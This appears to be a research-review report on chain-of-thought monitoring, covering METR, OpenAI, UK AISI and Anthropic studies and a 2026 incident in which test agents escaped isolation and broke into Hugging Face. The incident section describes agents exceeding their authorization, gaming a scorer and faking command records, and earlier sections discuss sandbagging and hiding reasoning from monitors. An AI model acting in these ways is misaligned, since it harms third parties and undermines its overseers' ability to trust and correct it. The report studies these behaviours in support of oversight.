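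The results depended on the definition of faithfulness. Under a strict definition, the reasoning had to acknowledge the clue, and the models often failed to do this even when the clue was complex. Under a looser definition, the reasoning only had to show the main steps of decoding the clue. METR illustrates the difference with the clue "7 + 8 × 2." A model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, and then add 7 to get 23. This reasoning gives a false source for the numbers, but a reader can still follow the calculation.

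METR examined 21,272 runs in which the models could not use the clue without written reasoning. There were only three in which a model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how it had decoded it.

METR also gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked it to decide whether the first model had solved the problem honestly. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the honest ones. It did almost as well when the clue was trivial, probably because reasoning that ends in a copied answer rarely contains a real solution. Prompting the models to hide their use of complex clues had little success, although METR does not treat this as proof that they couldn't.

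These results address much of the concern about low disclosure rates, but the test was artificial because METR had instructed the models to use the clues. The honest runs also came from easier problems than the dishonest ones, which may have made the two groups easier to tell apart.

If 10 in every 10,000 runs involved misbehavior, a monitor with these error rates would catch about 10 of them and wrongly flag about 380 honest runs, so someone would have to examine roughly 39 alerts for each real case.

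METR accepts that simple behavior, such as flattering a user or considering a job applicant's race or sex when reviewing a résumé, may leave no trace in the reasoning. It expects complex behavior, such as planning sabotage, to be much easier to detect. Overseers can sometimes make a simple deception harder by questioning two copies of a model separately. A model may be able to tell a lie without writing anything down, but both copies would have to produce the same lie.

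### Why faithfulness and monitorability need separate tests

A monitor can succeed with unfaithful reasoning, as METR's did. Li and colleagues show that the two properties can come apart in both directions.

In their security experiment, AI graders often misjudged a model's analysis of computer code. The researchers also suppressed a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with identifying a vulnerability. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. The result is modest evidence that what the model wrote about vulnerabilities was connected to what drove its answer, so the graders' mistakes don't show that the reasoning was unfaithful.

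In their other experiment, the monitor spotted every answer that an expert's supposed opinion had changed, and most of the reasoning mentioned the expert. But the researchers tried seven times to find where in the model the opinion had its effect and got no clear result, so they could not confirm that the reasoning described the influence accurately.

Li and colleagues apply this to a university that wants to check whether an AI tutor gives in to false claims of authority. The evidence would support using the monitor to flag similar cases, but not showing students the tutor's reasoning as an account of how it reached its answer. Li and colleagues want researchers to state which of these claims they are making and which links between the model, its text and the monitor they have tested.

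Monitors can also score well without checking the reasoning closely. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, gave eight AI monitors 237 solutions to difficult physics problems. Telling the monitors the correct answer raised their average accuracy at spotting flawed solutions from 64% to 80%, where guessing would score 50%. But there was no sign that it helped with the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

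The researchers then took solutions with wrong answers and told the monitors that those answers were correct. The share of solutions the monitors flagged fell by 66 percentage points, although the reasoning had not changed. The monitors had mostly been comparing answers, so they would be a poor safeguard against an agent whose work passes every test for the wrong reasons.

### Gaps in reasoning and gaps in manuals

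Boeing's manual for Lion Air looked complete, but it left out MCAS and described an alert that could not work on the airline's aircraft. A pilot who read it carefully would have become more confident without learning about the system that caused the crash.

An incomplete chain of thought can mislead in the same way. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but misclassifies them as a road sign, while its chain of thought reads "no obstacles ahead." Engineers who trusted that text might look for a fault in object detection when the fault was in classification.

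Boeing could fill the gap in its manual with a message to airlines, because the gap was the same for every pilot. A developer can't publish a list of corrections for a model's reasoning, because the gaps vary between models and even between attempts at the same question. However, an overseer can run a model again with one detail changed and see whether the answer changes, whether or not the reasoning mentions that detail. Lion Air's pilots had no safe way to experiment like this in flight. The method works only for influences that someone thinks to test, and a pilot who had never heard of MCAS would not have known to look for it.

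An overseer also has some idea of what a model's written reasoning is likely to leave out. If a model rejects a job applicant and its reasoning doesn't mention the applicant's age, that is weak evidence that age played no part, because the model could have taken age into account without mentioning it. Reasoning with no trace of a long, complicated fraud is better evidence that the model isn't committing one, as long as the fraud would be too complicated for that model to plan without writing the steps down.

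## The July 2025 joint warning and the measurements that followed

If an agent can't plan a complicated fraud without writing out the steps, developers have a strong reason to keep its writing readable. In July 2025, 41 researchers made this case in the paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The lead authors were Tomek Korbak of UK AISI and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. Eleven of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI and five at Anthropic. Others came from Meta, Amazon, METR and Redwood Research. Four more people endorsed the paper, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start a rival company.

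The researchers wrote as individuals, so the paper did not bind their employers. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, was happy with it but noted its limits in an online discussion: "All this does is create common knowledge, it doesn't commit anyone to anything."

### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues expect a model's reasoning to be informative partly out of necessity, because models cannot do some tasks without writing down intermediate steps. They also cite propensity, models' tendency to write out their thinking even when they don't have to.

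The argument from necessity is that the most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model secretly copying itself out of its developer's control, probably require long step-by-step work. A model has to do such work in its written reasoning, so planning one of these harms should leave readable traces.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge gaps in this argument. Some of the reasoning has to appear in the text, but the incriminating part might not. They also leave open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI with important tasks. An agent with access to a company's bank account, for example, could do serious damage with one simple transfer.

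*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (October 2026) reports the first examples of the gap between necessary and informative reasoning. The models needed their reasoning to reach the answer, but a monitor reading it could not identify what had influenced them. The monitor had to judge whether a particular attribute had been a key factor in the answer, which is a different task from noticing a plan to do harm. The result therefore weakens the argument from necessity but does not settle how well it holds for dangerous plans.

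Propensity probably explains many of monitoring's successes so far. Korbak and colleagues mention agents that followed malicious instructions on a web page and wrote that they were transferring money because the website had told them to. An agent hardly needs to write that down to make a transfer. Korbak and colleagues do not estimate how much of monitoring's success came from necessity and how much from propensity. The difference matters because a habit is easier to lose than a necessity. A model might drop the habit after learning that someone reads its reasoning, or because training rewarded shorter text.

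### Threats to readable reasoning

Korbak and colleagues list several threats, including penalties on the reasoning, spillover from training on answers, and new designs that let a model reason without text. They also warn that a model's language could drift. Earlier training relied heavily on text that people had written or rated, whereas reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards whatever text leads to the right answer. With enough of this training, the reasoning might stop being legible English.

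Small signs of drift had already appeared. In the online discussion, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research quoted an OpenAI model that had written "So we need arguable?" while working on code. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of the paper's senior authors, thought pressure to shorten the reasoning might explain such passages. A reader could still follow most of the example, though it took some effort.

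Using a model's reasoning to find and fix flaws in training tests is otherwise safer than penalizing the reasoning, but it poses a less obvious threat. The developer will mostly fix the flaws that models write about exploiting. Flaws that models exploit without mentioning them remain in the next training run, where exploiting them still earns rewards. Korbak and colleagues call this "evolutionary pressure" and think it might gradually make reasoning less informative, even though no single run penalizes it.

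### Requests to developers and researchers

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the documents that describe how a company tested a model before release), and weigh them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a company might return to an earlier version of the model. If a new design made reasoning unreadable, the company should consider whether to use that design, and should explain its decision.

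Korbak and colleagues asked companies to consider monitorability but set no minimum score. They allowed that a company might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if training the reasoning directly made a model much safer. They made no recommendation on whether users should see the raw reasoning. Users who saw it could report problems, but companies might then train the reasoning to avoid embarrassment.

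Researchers' tasks included finding out which kinds of training make reasoning harder to monitor, whether models can hide their reasoning on purpose, and when a monitor is good enough to rely on. Accuracy alone does not settle the last question, because a monitor that raises many false alarms may still be useful if the system can easily discard a suspicious action and have the model try again, and a monitor that catches ordinary mistakes may fail against a model that is trying to evade it.

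Korbak and colleagues recommended monitoring a model's written reasoning only as an addition to other safety work. They wrote that when a task doesn't require written reasoning, a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of good behavior. They also warned that more advanced models might learn to stop thinking out loud or to disguise what they write. When they announced the paper, the lead authors described monitoring as a measure for the "medium term" that might not scale to superintelligence, even if a superintelligent AI still reasoned in English.

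Jacob Hilton, also in the online discussion, doubted that it would last even that long. He recalled that many safety researchers had once wanted developers to reward good reasoning steps instead of correct final answers, but developers rewarded final answers because that worked better. He expected them to abandon a rule against training the reasoning just as quickly if breaking it became useful enough. Shah disputed this history, saying that many people at OpenAI had preferred to reward only answers to keep training pressure off the reasoning, but he roughly agreed with Hilton's conclusions. On either account, the episode is a reason to expect commercial pressure on any such rule.

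### The Frontier Model Forum's brief

The AI industry responded collectively on January 27, 2026, when the Frontier Model Forum recommended four norms to developers: publishing monitorability tests, not training reasoning to "look nice," preferring designs that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, and treating monitorability as a key safety feature. Under the last norm, for example, a company might reject a change that made its model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read.

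The forum was firmer about design than Korbak and colleagues. It wanted developers to prefer models that reason in text until other ways of looking inside a model give similar insight. But two of the four norms begin with "all else equal," and the forum said other considerations could override several of its recommendations. A company could therefore train its model's reasoning or adopt an opaque design without clearly departing from the brief.

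The forum also declined to recommend that companies publish raw reasoning, because public scrutiny might push them to clean it up. This argument is convenient for developers, who have other reasons to keep the text private, but OpenAI's 2025 experiment gives it some support. Users who see only summaries would still depend on the company to read the original.

### OpenAI's tests of monitorability

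OpenAI's December 2025 paper *Monitoring Monitorability* contains 13 evaluations in 24 environments, the settings in which a model works on a task. The evaluations are of three kinds and cover ordinary problem-solving as well as bias, flattery, cheating and lying.

| Kind of test | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change one thing, such as adding a hint, and compare the model's behavior with and without it | Whether the change affected the answer |
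| Process | Choose a problem that experts know has only a few possible solutions | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome-property | Choose a task where they can reliably check the result for something, such as cheating | Whether the result has that property |

The intervention tests build on the hint tests that other researchers had used to study faithfulness. The process tests cover normal work, in which the model may be doing nothing wrong. These tests are useful because a monitor has little misbehavior to detect in models that seldom misbehave.

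The score for each test is the product of the true positive rate (the share of real cases that the monitor flags) and the true negative rate (the share of other cases that it leaves alone). OpenAI calls this score g-mean² because it is the square of the geometric mean of the two rates. Other researchers have also adopted it, as in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*.

Suppose an agent cheats in 200 runs and works honestly in 800. The monitor flags 160 of the cheating runs and 80 of the honest ones.

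- The true positive rate is 160 / 200 = 0.8.
- The true negative rate is 720 / 800 = 0.9.
- The score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

A monitor that never flagged anything would be right about 80% of these runs but would score zero, because it would catch no cheating. A monitor that flagged a share *q* of all runs at random would score *q*(1 − *q*) on average, which is at most 0.25, so only a score above 0.25 shows that a monitor does better than random flagging.

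The score does not account for how rare misbehavior is. The monitor in METR's test of complex clues would score about 0.96, even though most of its alerts would be false if misbehavior were rare. The score also gives missed cheating and false alarms equal weight. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 60% of honest runs scores the same as one that catches 60% and clears 90%, although a bank would probably prefer the first and a busy software company the second.

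Intervention tests also have to allow for answers the model would have given anyway. If it chooses option C in 9 of 30 attempts without a hint and in 24 of 30 with one, the hint accounts for only about 15 of the 24.

### Results with and without the reasoning

In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final outputs. OpenAI judged most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so." It compared its own models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, three models from other developers for which the full reasoning was available.

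The results were uneven. Monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This fits METR's expectation that simple behavior may leave little trace in a model's reasoning.

Monitors generally did better when they were more capable or reasoned longer about what they read. The extra reasoning helped more when they could see the chain of thought than when they could see only actions and answers. This suggests that developers could improve oversight by spending more on monitors, at least while the chain of thought contains useful evidence.

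OpenAI also tried questioning the model after it had answered, with questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The model's reasoning about the question gave monitors more information, especially when its original reasoning had been brief. Its reply alone gave them less. The results are preliminary, but an investigator could use the method after something has gone wrong, using the extra computation only in suspicious cases.

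### Longer reasoning, larger models and more training

Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Longer text gives a monitor more to examine, though more reasoning takes more time and costs more money.

Larger models were harder to monitor in some comparisons. A larger model does more calculation for each token it writes, so it may do more of its reasoning between tokens, where no monitor can read it. OpenAI trained a series of models with amounts of computation that varied a hundredfold in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. It then trained them all on the same reinforcement learning problems and compared versions with similar ability.

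A small model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. Choosing the small model takes more computation and slightly weakens performance, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax." OpenAI thinks this tradeoff may become necessary in high-stakes work, but a company would have a clear reason to avoid it if its competitors did.

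The comparison is less reliable than the one between monitors with and without reasoning. OpenAI trained each model in the series only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the pattern well. The researchers also measured ability on math, science and coding problems similar to the training problems.

Reinforcement learning affected monitorability less than many researchers had feared. OpenAI tracked monitorability during two of its major training runs and found that it rose at first and then changed little. OpenAI acknowledges that two runs can't rule out a decline in larger ones.

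One test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, did appear to show a decline, with the score falling late in one of the runs. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) attributed the drop to an error in the method. By that stage the model had largely stopped sandbagging in response to the prompt, so many of its wrong answers were genuine mistakes, and the researchers had lowered the monitor's score for finding no sandbagging in them.

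The original method kept every problem on which the prompt seemed to have an effect. If a prompt has no real effect, random variation will still make it appear to have one about half the time. Guan and colleagues now use 18 of the 30 attempts in each condition to decide whether the effect is large enough to trust, and the other 12 to calculate the score. If they used the same attempts for both, the problems that passed would tend to be those where chance had exaggerated the effect.

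From about step 600 of the training run onward, the new method left too few problems to report a score. The correction therefore removes the evidence of a decline, but it also leaves unknown how monitorable sandbagging would have been later in training.

OpenAI produced both the original tests and the correction, mostly assessing its own models. In April 2026 it released most of the data and code so others could check the results and test more models. It also promised to report monitorability in future system cards and added scores to several existing ones, close to what Korbak and colleagues had requested. In a talk based on the joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak welcomed discussion of monitorability in system cards from Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well.

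OpenAI acknowledges that its tests may be unrealistic and that models may recognize them as tests. Boeing's simulator trials had a similar weakness because they left out the alarms that a real failure would trigger. A monitor that does well when it has one thing to look for may do worse on a long task where it has to detect something unexpected.

### Whether models can control their reasoning

None of these results shows what would happen if a model tried to mislead its monitor. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* (March 2026), Chen, McCarthy and colleagues worked with OpenAI to measure one skill this would require. They tested CoT controllability, a model's ability to shape its reasoning text on instruction.

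The CoT-Control test has 14,076 tasks from well-known collections of science, coding and other problems, each with an instruction about the model's reasoning. The model might have to solve a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning, write its reasoning only in lowercase, or add a given word to every sentence of it. The score is the share of attempts in which the reasoning follows the instruction.

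Thirteen leading models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions about its reasoning 2.7% of the time and similar instructions about its final output 61.9% of the time. The conference version of the paper reports that Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 5% of the time on instructions such as avoiding a word. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule and then kept breaking it, so they had evidently understood it.

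OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* calls models' inability to control their reasoning "a feature, not a bug." The low scores reassured the researchers because hiding a plan seems harder than avoiding a word. A model that cannot keep "chromosome" out of its reasoning probably cannot remove every sign of a harmful plan while carrying it out.

Models also had less control over their reasoning when problems were harder and when they reasoned for longer, which is when monitors most need that reasoning. Control scores fell with reinforcement learning too, by more than a factor of ten over the training of one small open model. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but the effect faded at the largest sizes.

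Length may matter partly because each additional sentence is another chance to slip. If a model breaks a rule in one sentence out of every 100 and a single slip counts as failure, it has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 sentences without a slip (0.99^100), but only about a 5% chance of getting through 300. A model hiding a plan would face the same problem, since one careless sentence could give it away. However, this effect would not help a monitor if the model could carry out the plan with very little reasoning.

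Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by up to 4 percentage points, a noticeable change when scores are this low. The researchers also searched automatically for prompts that would improve control. The prompts they found worked on the instructions used in the search but transferred poorly to new ones.

### What low controllability leaves open

The test measures how well a model controls its reasoning when a user tells it to, whereas the danger is a model that does so for its own ends. Chen and colleagues used instructions because current models have little motive to hide anything. A model might control its reasoning better with practice or a stronger motive, or it might be better at some kinds of control that the test didn't include.

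One reader of the study worried more about excuses than about forbidden words. The agent that invents a $40 expense doesn't have to avoid the word "expense," because it can write that the money was probably a courier fee. The researchers replied that persuasive excuses probably take more effort than avoiding a word, but they had not tested this. Their reply is not very convincing for simple deceptions, since language models are good at writing plausible sentences.

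Training can also hide a model's misbehavior without the model deliberately controlling its reasoning, as happened with OpenAI's cheating agent. OpenAI acknowledges that low controllability cannot protect against this kind of training pressure. It treats the test as an early warning and began reporting the results in system cards with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

How much warning the test gives is uncertain. OpenAI's summary associated lower controllability with higher monitorability. But *The First Few Tokens Matter*, an October 2026 follow-up, compared 12 models on six of OpenAI's monitorability tests and found that the relationship depended on what researchers asked models to control and which test they used. A change in one score is therefore not a reliable guide to the other, so developers need to measure both.

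The reason for the low scores was also unknown. GPT-5.1 had more control than GPT-5, possibly because it had learned to adjust how long it reasons. If a training change made for another purpose can increase control, a later model could gain much more of it without its developer intending this.

### The outlook in spring 2026

At the end of April 2026, it was reasonable to believe that reading a model's reasoning gave overseers a large advantage over watching its actions alone, particularly on difficult tasks, and that leading models could not yet disguise long reasoning at will. There was much less reason to expect either to last, because the evidence on reinforcement learning came from two training runs, nobody could explain why models had so little control over their reasoning, and models were getting better at solving problems without writing anything. GPT-6 Astra later gave good reason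 to revise this judgment.

UK AISI published a more systematic forecast, *Loss of Oversight*, on May 21, 2026. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities, and reviewed the research. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight are "likely to erode, absent effective intervention." They considered chain of thought the most informative signal available to monitors, but thought it was under significant pressure.

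The forecast identifies more than 20 ways oversight could get worse. Some involve the reasoning text, while others involve models that recognize tests or store memories in a form people can't read. The researchers estimated how likely each was to reach a given level of severity before AI fully automates AI research and development. In these ratings, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 75%.

Even when each of several threats is uncertain, a forecast that at least one will occur can be fairly confident. If three threats were independent and each had a 60% chance of occurring, the chance of escaping all three would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. The real threats are not independent, since some share causes such as larger training runs, so the chance of escaping them all is probably higher. The estimates are also judgments, which nobody can check the way they can check a monitor's score.

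The experts disagreed on some of the most important points, including whether models that reason internally will replace those that reason in text, which would remove much of what monitors now read. They also disagreed on whether watching actions, and being able to block or reverse them, would be enough to prevent harm. If it would, losing readable reasoning would matter less.

In a personal note on the report, lead author Jordan Taylor described current oversight as "pretty decent" and thought that people could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did bad things. The concern was that oversight might become harder. According to UK AISI, some of the loss of oversight could also go unnoticed, because developers don't routinely track many of the properties it depends on.

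The report therefore recommends that developers state which of these properties their safety claims rely on, measure them repeatedly and forecast whether they will last, so that safety arguments do not "silently expire." A similar failure occurred with MCAS, when the FAA's training specialists kept relying on a description that Boeing's redesign had made outdated.

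## The 2026 Hugging Face incident and the reasoning logs

In July 2026, two months after UK AISI's forecast, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents wrote about this openly in their reasoning and often noted that it was outside their task. OpenAI had monitors that could read such text but was not running them on this test.

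### The break-in and its discovery

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a practice program and retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

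The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of these may be impossible. Agents that got stuck on them rarely gave up. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but the agents got around both restrictions and used a shared internal server as a message board. From July 8 to July 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

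The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left one another notes during training and reached the internet | One team saw signs of both in late May |
| June 27 | Probed OpenAI's internal network | Staff followed up an alert, found the message board and let the test continue |
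| July 4–5 | Overloaded the server that held the message board | Staff found that agents had taken control of the server, and rebuilt it |
| July 8 | Set up a new message board | Nothing |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| July 19 | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led to an investigation |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

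Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20, nine days after the break-in began. Its investigation started with a security tool's alert about unusual account activity, so OpenAI discovered the incident through the agents' actions, not their reasoning.

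### Why no monitor was reading

OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning in many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding work. It had focused on coding agents and paid less attention to research tests such as ExploitGym, where it relied on isolation to contain the agents.

OpenAI turned off safeguards that block hacking because they would have kept the test from measuring the agents' full ability. This does not explain the missing monitors, since a monitor that only reads and raises an alarm would not have stopped the agents from working on their tasks.

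Staff had also seen warning signs without recognizing their importance. The on-call responders who found the message board in June advised that the test did not need to stop. In July, the leaders handling the server's failure did not know about the board or understand that the agents were coordinating. Information was similarly lost between the two Lion Air crews when the captain who had stopped MCAS left the checklist he used out of the aircraft's log.

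### Whether monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It bases this on running its monitors over the stored records afterwards.

The claim is plausible because the agents wrote plainly. One reasoned that "The user only authorizes target server," not Hugging Face's systems. There was also more time to act than the Lion Air 610 crew had, which was only minutes. More than two days passed between the first message on the new board and the break-in, so a monitor that took several hours to read this reasoning could still have been useful.

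But the claim is about the system OpenAI had in late August, after weeks of studying the incident. For its wider review of past training and tests, OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to find the kinds of behavior involved. It does not explain how much of what it learned from the incident went into the system behind the claim, and it published no detection or false-alarm rates.

False alarms matter a lot in a hacking test because agents working as intended also write about exploiting flaws. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 agents, staff would have about 200 false alarms to handle. METR did not check OpenAI's claim because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the agreed scope of its investigation.

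It is also unclear from the claim how much the reasoning itself would have helped, because OpenAI's monitors see actions too. A separate OpenAI tool reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested, so watching the actions might have been enough.

An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and staff had let the test continue after the alert on June 27. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It has also extended reasoning monitors to all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) points out that these monitors offer protection only while the reasoning remains monitorable,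 which became less certain with OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra.

### What the reasoning revealed afterwards

In July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quoted one outsider who wanted to know whether the "top-level agent" had known about the hacking and how it had rationalized its behavior. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to answer such questions. They had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long.

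No single agent was in charge. Some agents coordinated large groups of others, but all had started on separate tasks. The investigators traced messages back to the agents that wrote and read them, then looked at the reasoning around each message. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol search all the transcripts for particular behavior, such as deceiving people or considering whether to warn them.

The reasoning logs showed that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face in the hope of learning how an automated scorer worked, so they could fool it. They had worked out how to produce the correct flags within hours of setting up the board. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw. This changed the early explanation, repeated in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*,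 that the agents broke in to steal solutions.

OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. An investigator with only the record of their actions would have struggled to explain why they kept going.

METR's AI analysts examined 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest period. They found that 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping fellow agents. Many had several motives. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

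The agents also knew they were exceeding their instructions. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. One agent acknowledged that the hacking was out of scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to cause unauthorized harm until a fellow agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it took as authorization.

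A few agents refused to take part, but more than 90% of those already established on the board joined in. Only three to six considered alerting a human, and none did. Some noted that they had no obvious way to do so, a problem developers could fix.

### Faked records and candid reasoning

Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but seldom about hiding from people. In one of the clearest exceptions, an agent wrote a harmless-sounding description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code.

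The agents put much more effort into deceiving the scorer they imagined. At least 96 transcripts contained faked entries, in which the record showed one command while the agent had run another or altered the result. All the examples METR found were small experiments, but it could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

In one experiment, the recorded command should have produced "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". The agent wrote in its reasoning that the trick had worked. This is a strong argument for keeping the reasoning, because a monitor that saw only the actions would have relied on a false record.

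However, OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, since the faked entries were in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. The monitors may use a different record, but OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy.

METR found no sign that agents had manipulated their reasoning, even though a scorer with access to the full transcript could have read it. One agent wondered, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" One possible explanation, METR suggests, is that OpenAI's policy of not training on the reasoning may have left agents unconcerned about who read it. If so, the policy helped preserve the evidence.

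### The limits of METR's access

OpenAI chose the period METR could investigate, June 26 to July 13. This left out the first notes in May and the attack on OpenAI's own research cluster on July 19. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase the others. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

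The amount of data also affected what METR found. Its first set of about 285 transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. METR discovered the faked entries, which its first search for deception had missed, only after OpenAI supplied enough data to cover a little over 90%.

Six days was far too short for people to read everything, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Its description of the disguised change to Hugging Face's code did not make clear that the change was malicious. METR did not catch Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

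METR did not investigate how training produced the behavior or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's review found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems increased during training, as did serious cases of unauthorized communication. METR also could not rerun the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, so it could not test whether changing a stated reason would have changed what the agents did.

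Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the LessWrong version of METR's report, wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence the NTSB has.

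### Anthropic's change of mind

Anthropic's investigation of its own models shows what can go wrong when investigators assume that written reasoning is accurate. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the models connected. Anthropic found the three incidents by searching stored transcripts. In August it found a fourth, which had gone unnoticed since January.

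At first, Anthropic attributed the attacks mainly to the setup error, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and acknowledged that it should not have relied only on Claude's stated beliefs.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software on a public site. In its reasoning during the incident, the model clearly treated only about 1% of the results of its actions as signs that the internet was real. When Anthropic showed the same results one at a time to fresh copies of the model, they judged 79% to be real. Anthropic also edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real, then ran the model from that point. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally carried on, and it stopped trying to publish the software on the real site only when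 the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the four incidents, but the model's account was not necessarily frank. When asked in follow-up tests whether its actions might cause real harm, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when told that its answer would be private.

One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have caught two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. It would have missed the third, the Mythos 5 incident, even though it read the reasoning, because the model's claims about a simulation led it to classify the incident as causing no real harm. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behavior reliably in tests. Putting a monitor on every test would still solve only part of the problem, because the monitor must also check the reasoning against what is actually happening.

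### How far the flight recorder comparison goes

The 737 MAX's flight recorders captured what MCAS did, but investigators could read them only after the crash. OpenAI's reasoning logs likewise gave no protection during the break-in, because no one was reading them. In both cases the records could only help prevent a repeat.

Comparing the reasoning logs to a flight recorder makes OpenAI's failure look more excusable than it was. A flight recorder isn't designed to warn a crew, and nobody on the ground could read it during the flight. OpenAI already had software that could read its agents' reasoning as they worked, and was using it elsewhere.

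Flight recorders and reasoning logs also differ as evidence. A flight recorder stores measurements and commands, which MCAS could not alter, but investigators needed Boeing's design documents to explain why the software acted as it did. A reasoning log can provide an explanation immediately, but the system under investigation wrote it. In the OpenAI case, some agents had falsified the accompanying record of their actions.

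## GPT-6 Astra and the decline in monitorability during 2026

On September 3, 2026, about six weeks after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, the company released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

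Astra was also the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This makes a monitor's mistakes more dangerous.

### Three monitors

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company tested Astra and Sol, using the monitorability tests it had introduced in December 2025 and three newer ones. Sol monitored both models, and OpenAI compared three versions of the monitor.

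| Monitor | What it could read | Score for Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | The task and the chain of thought | Lower at most lengths of reasoning |
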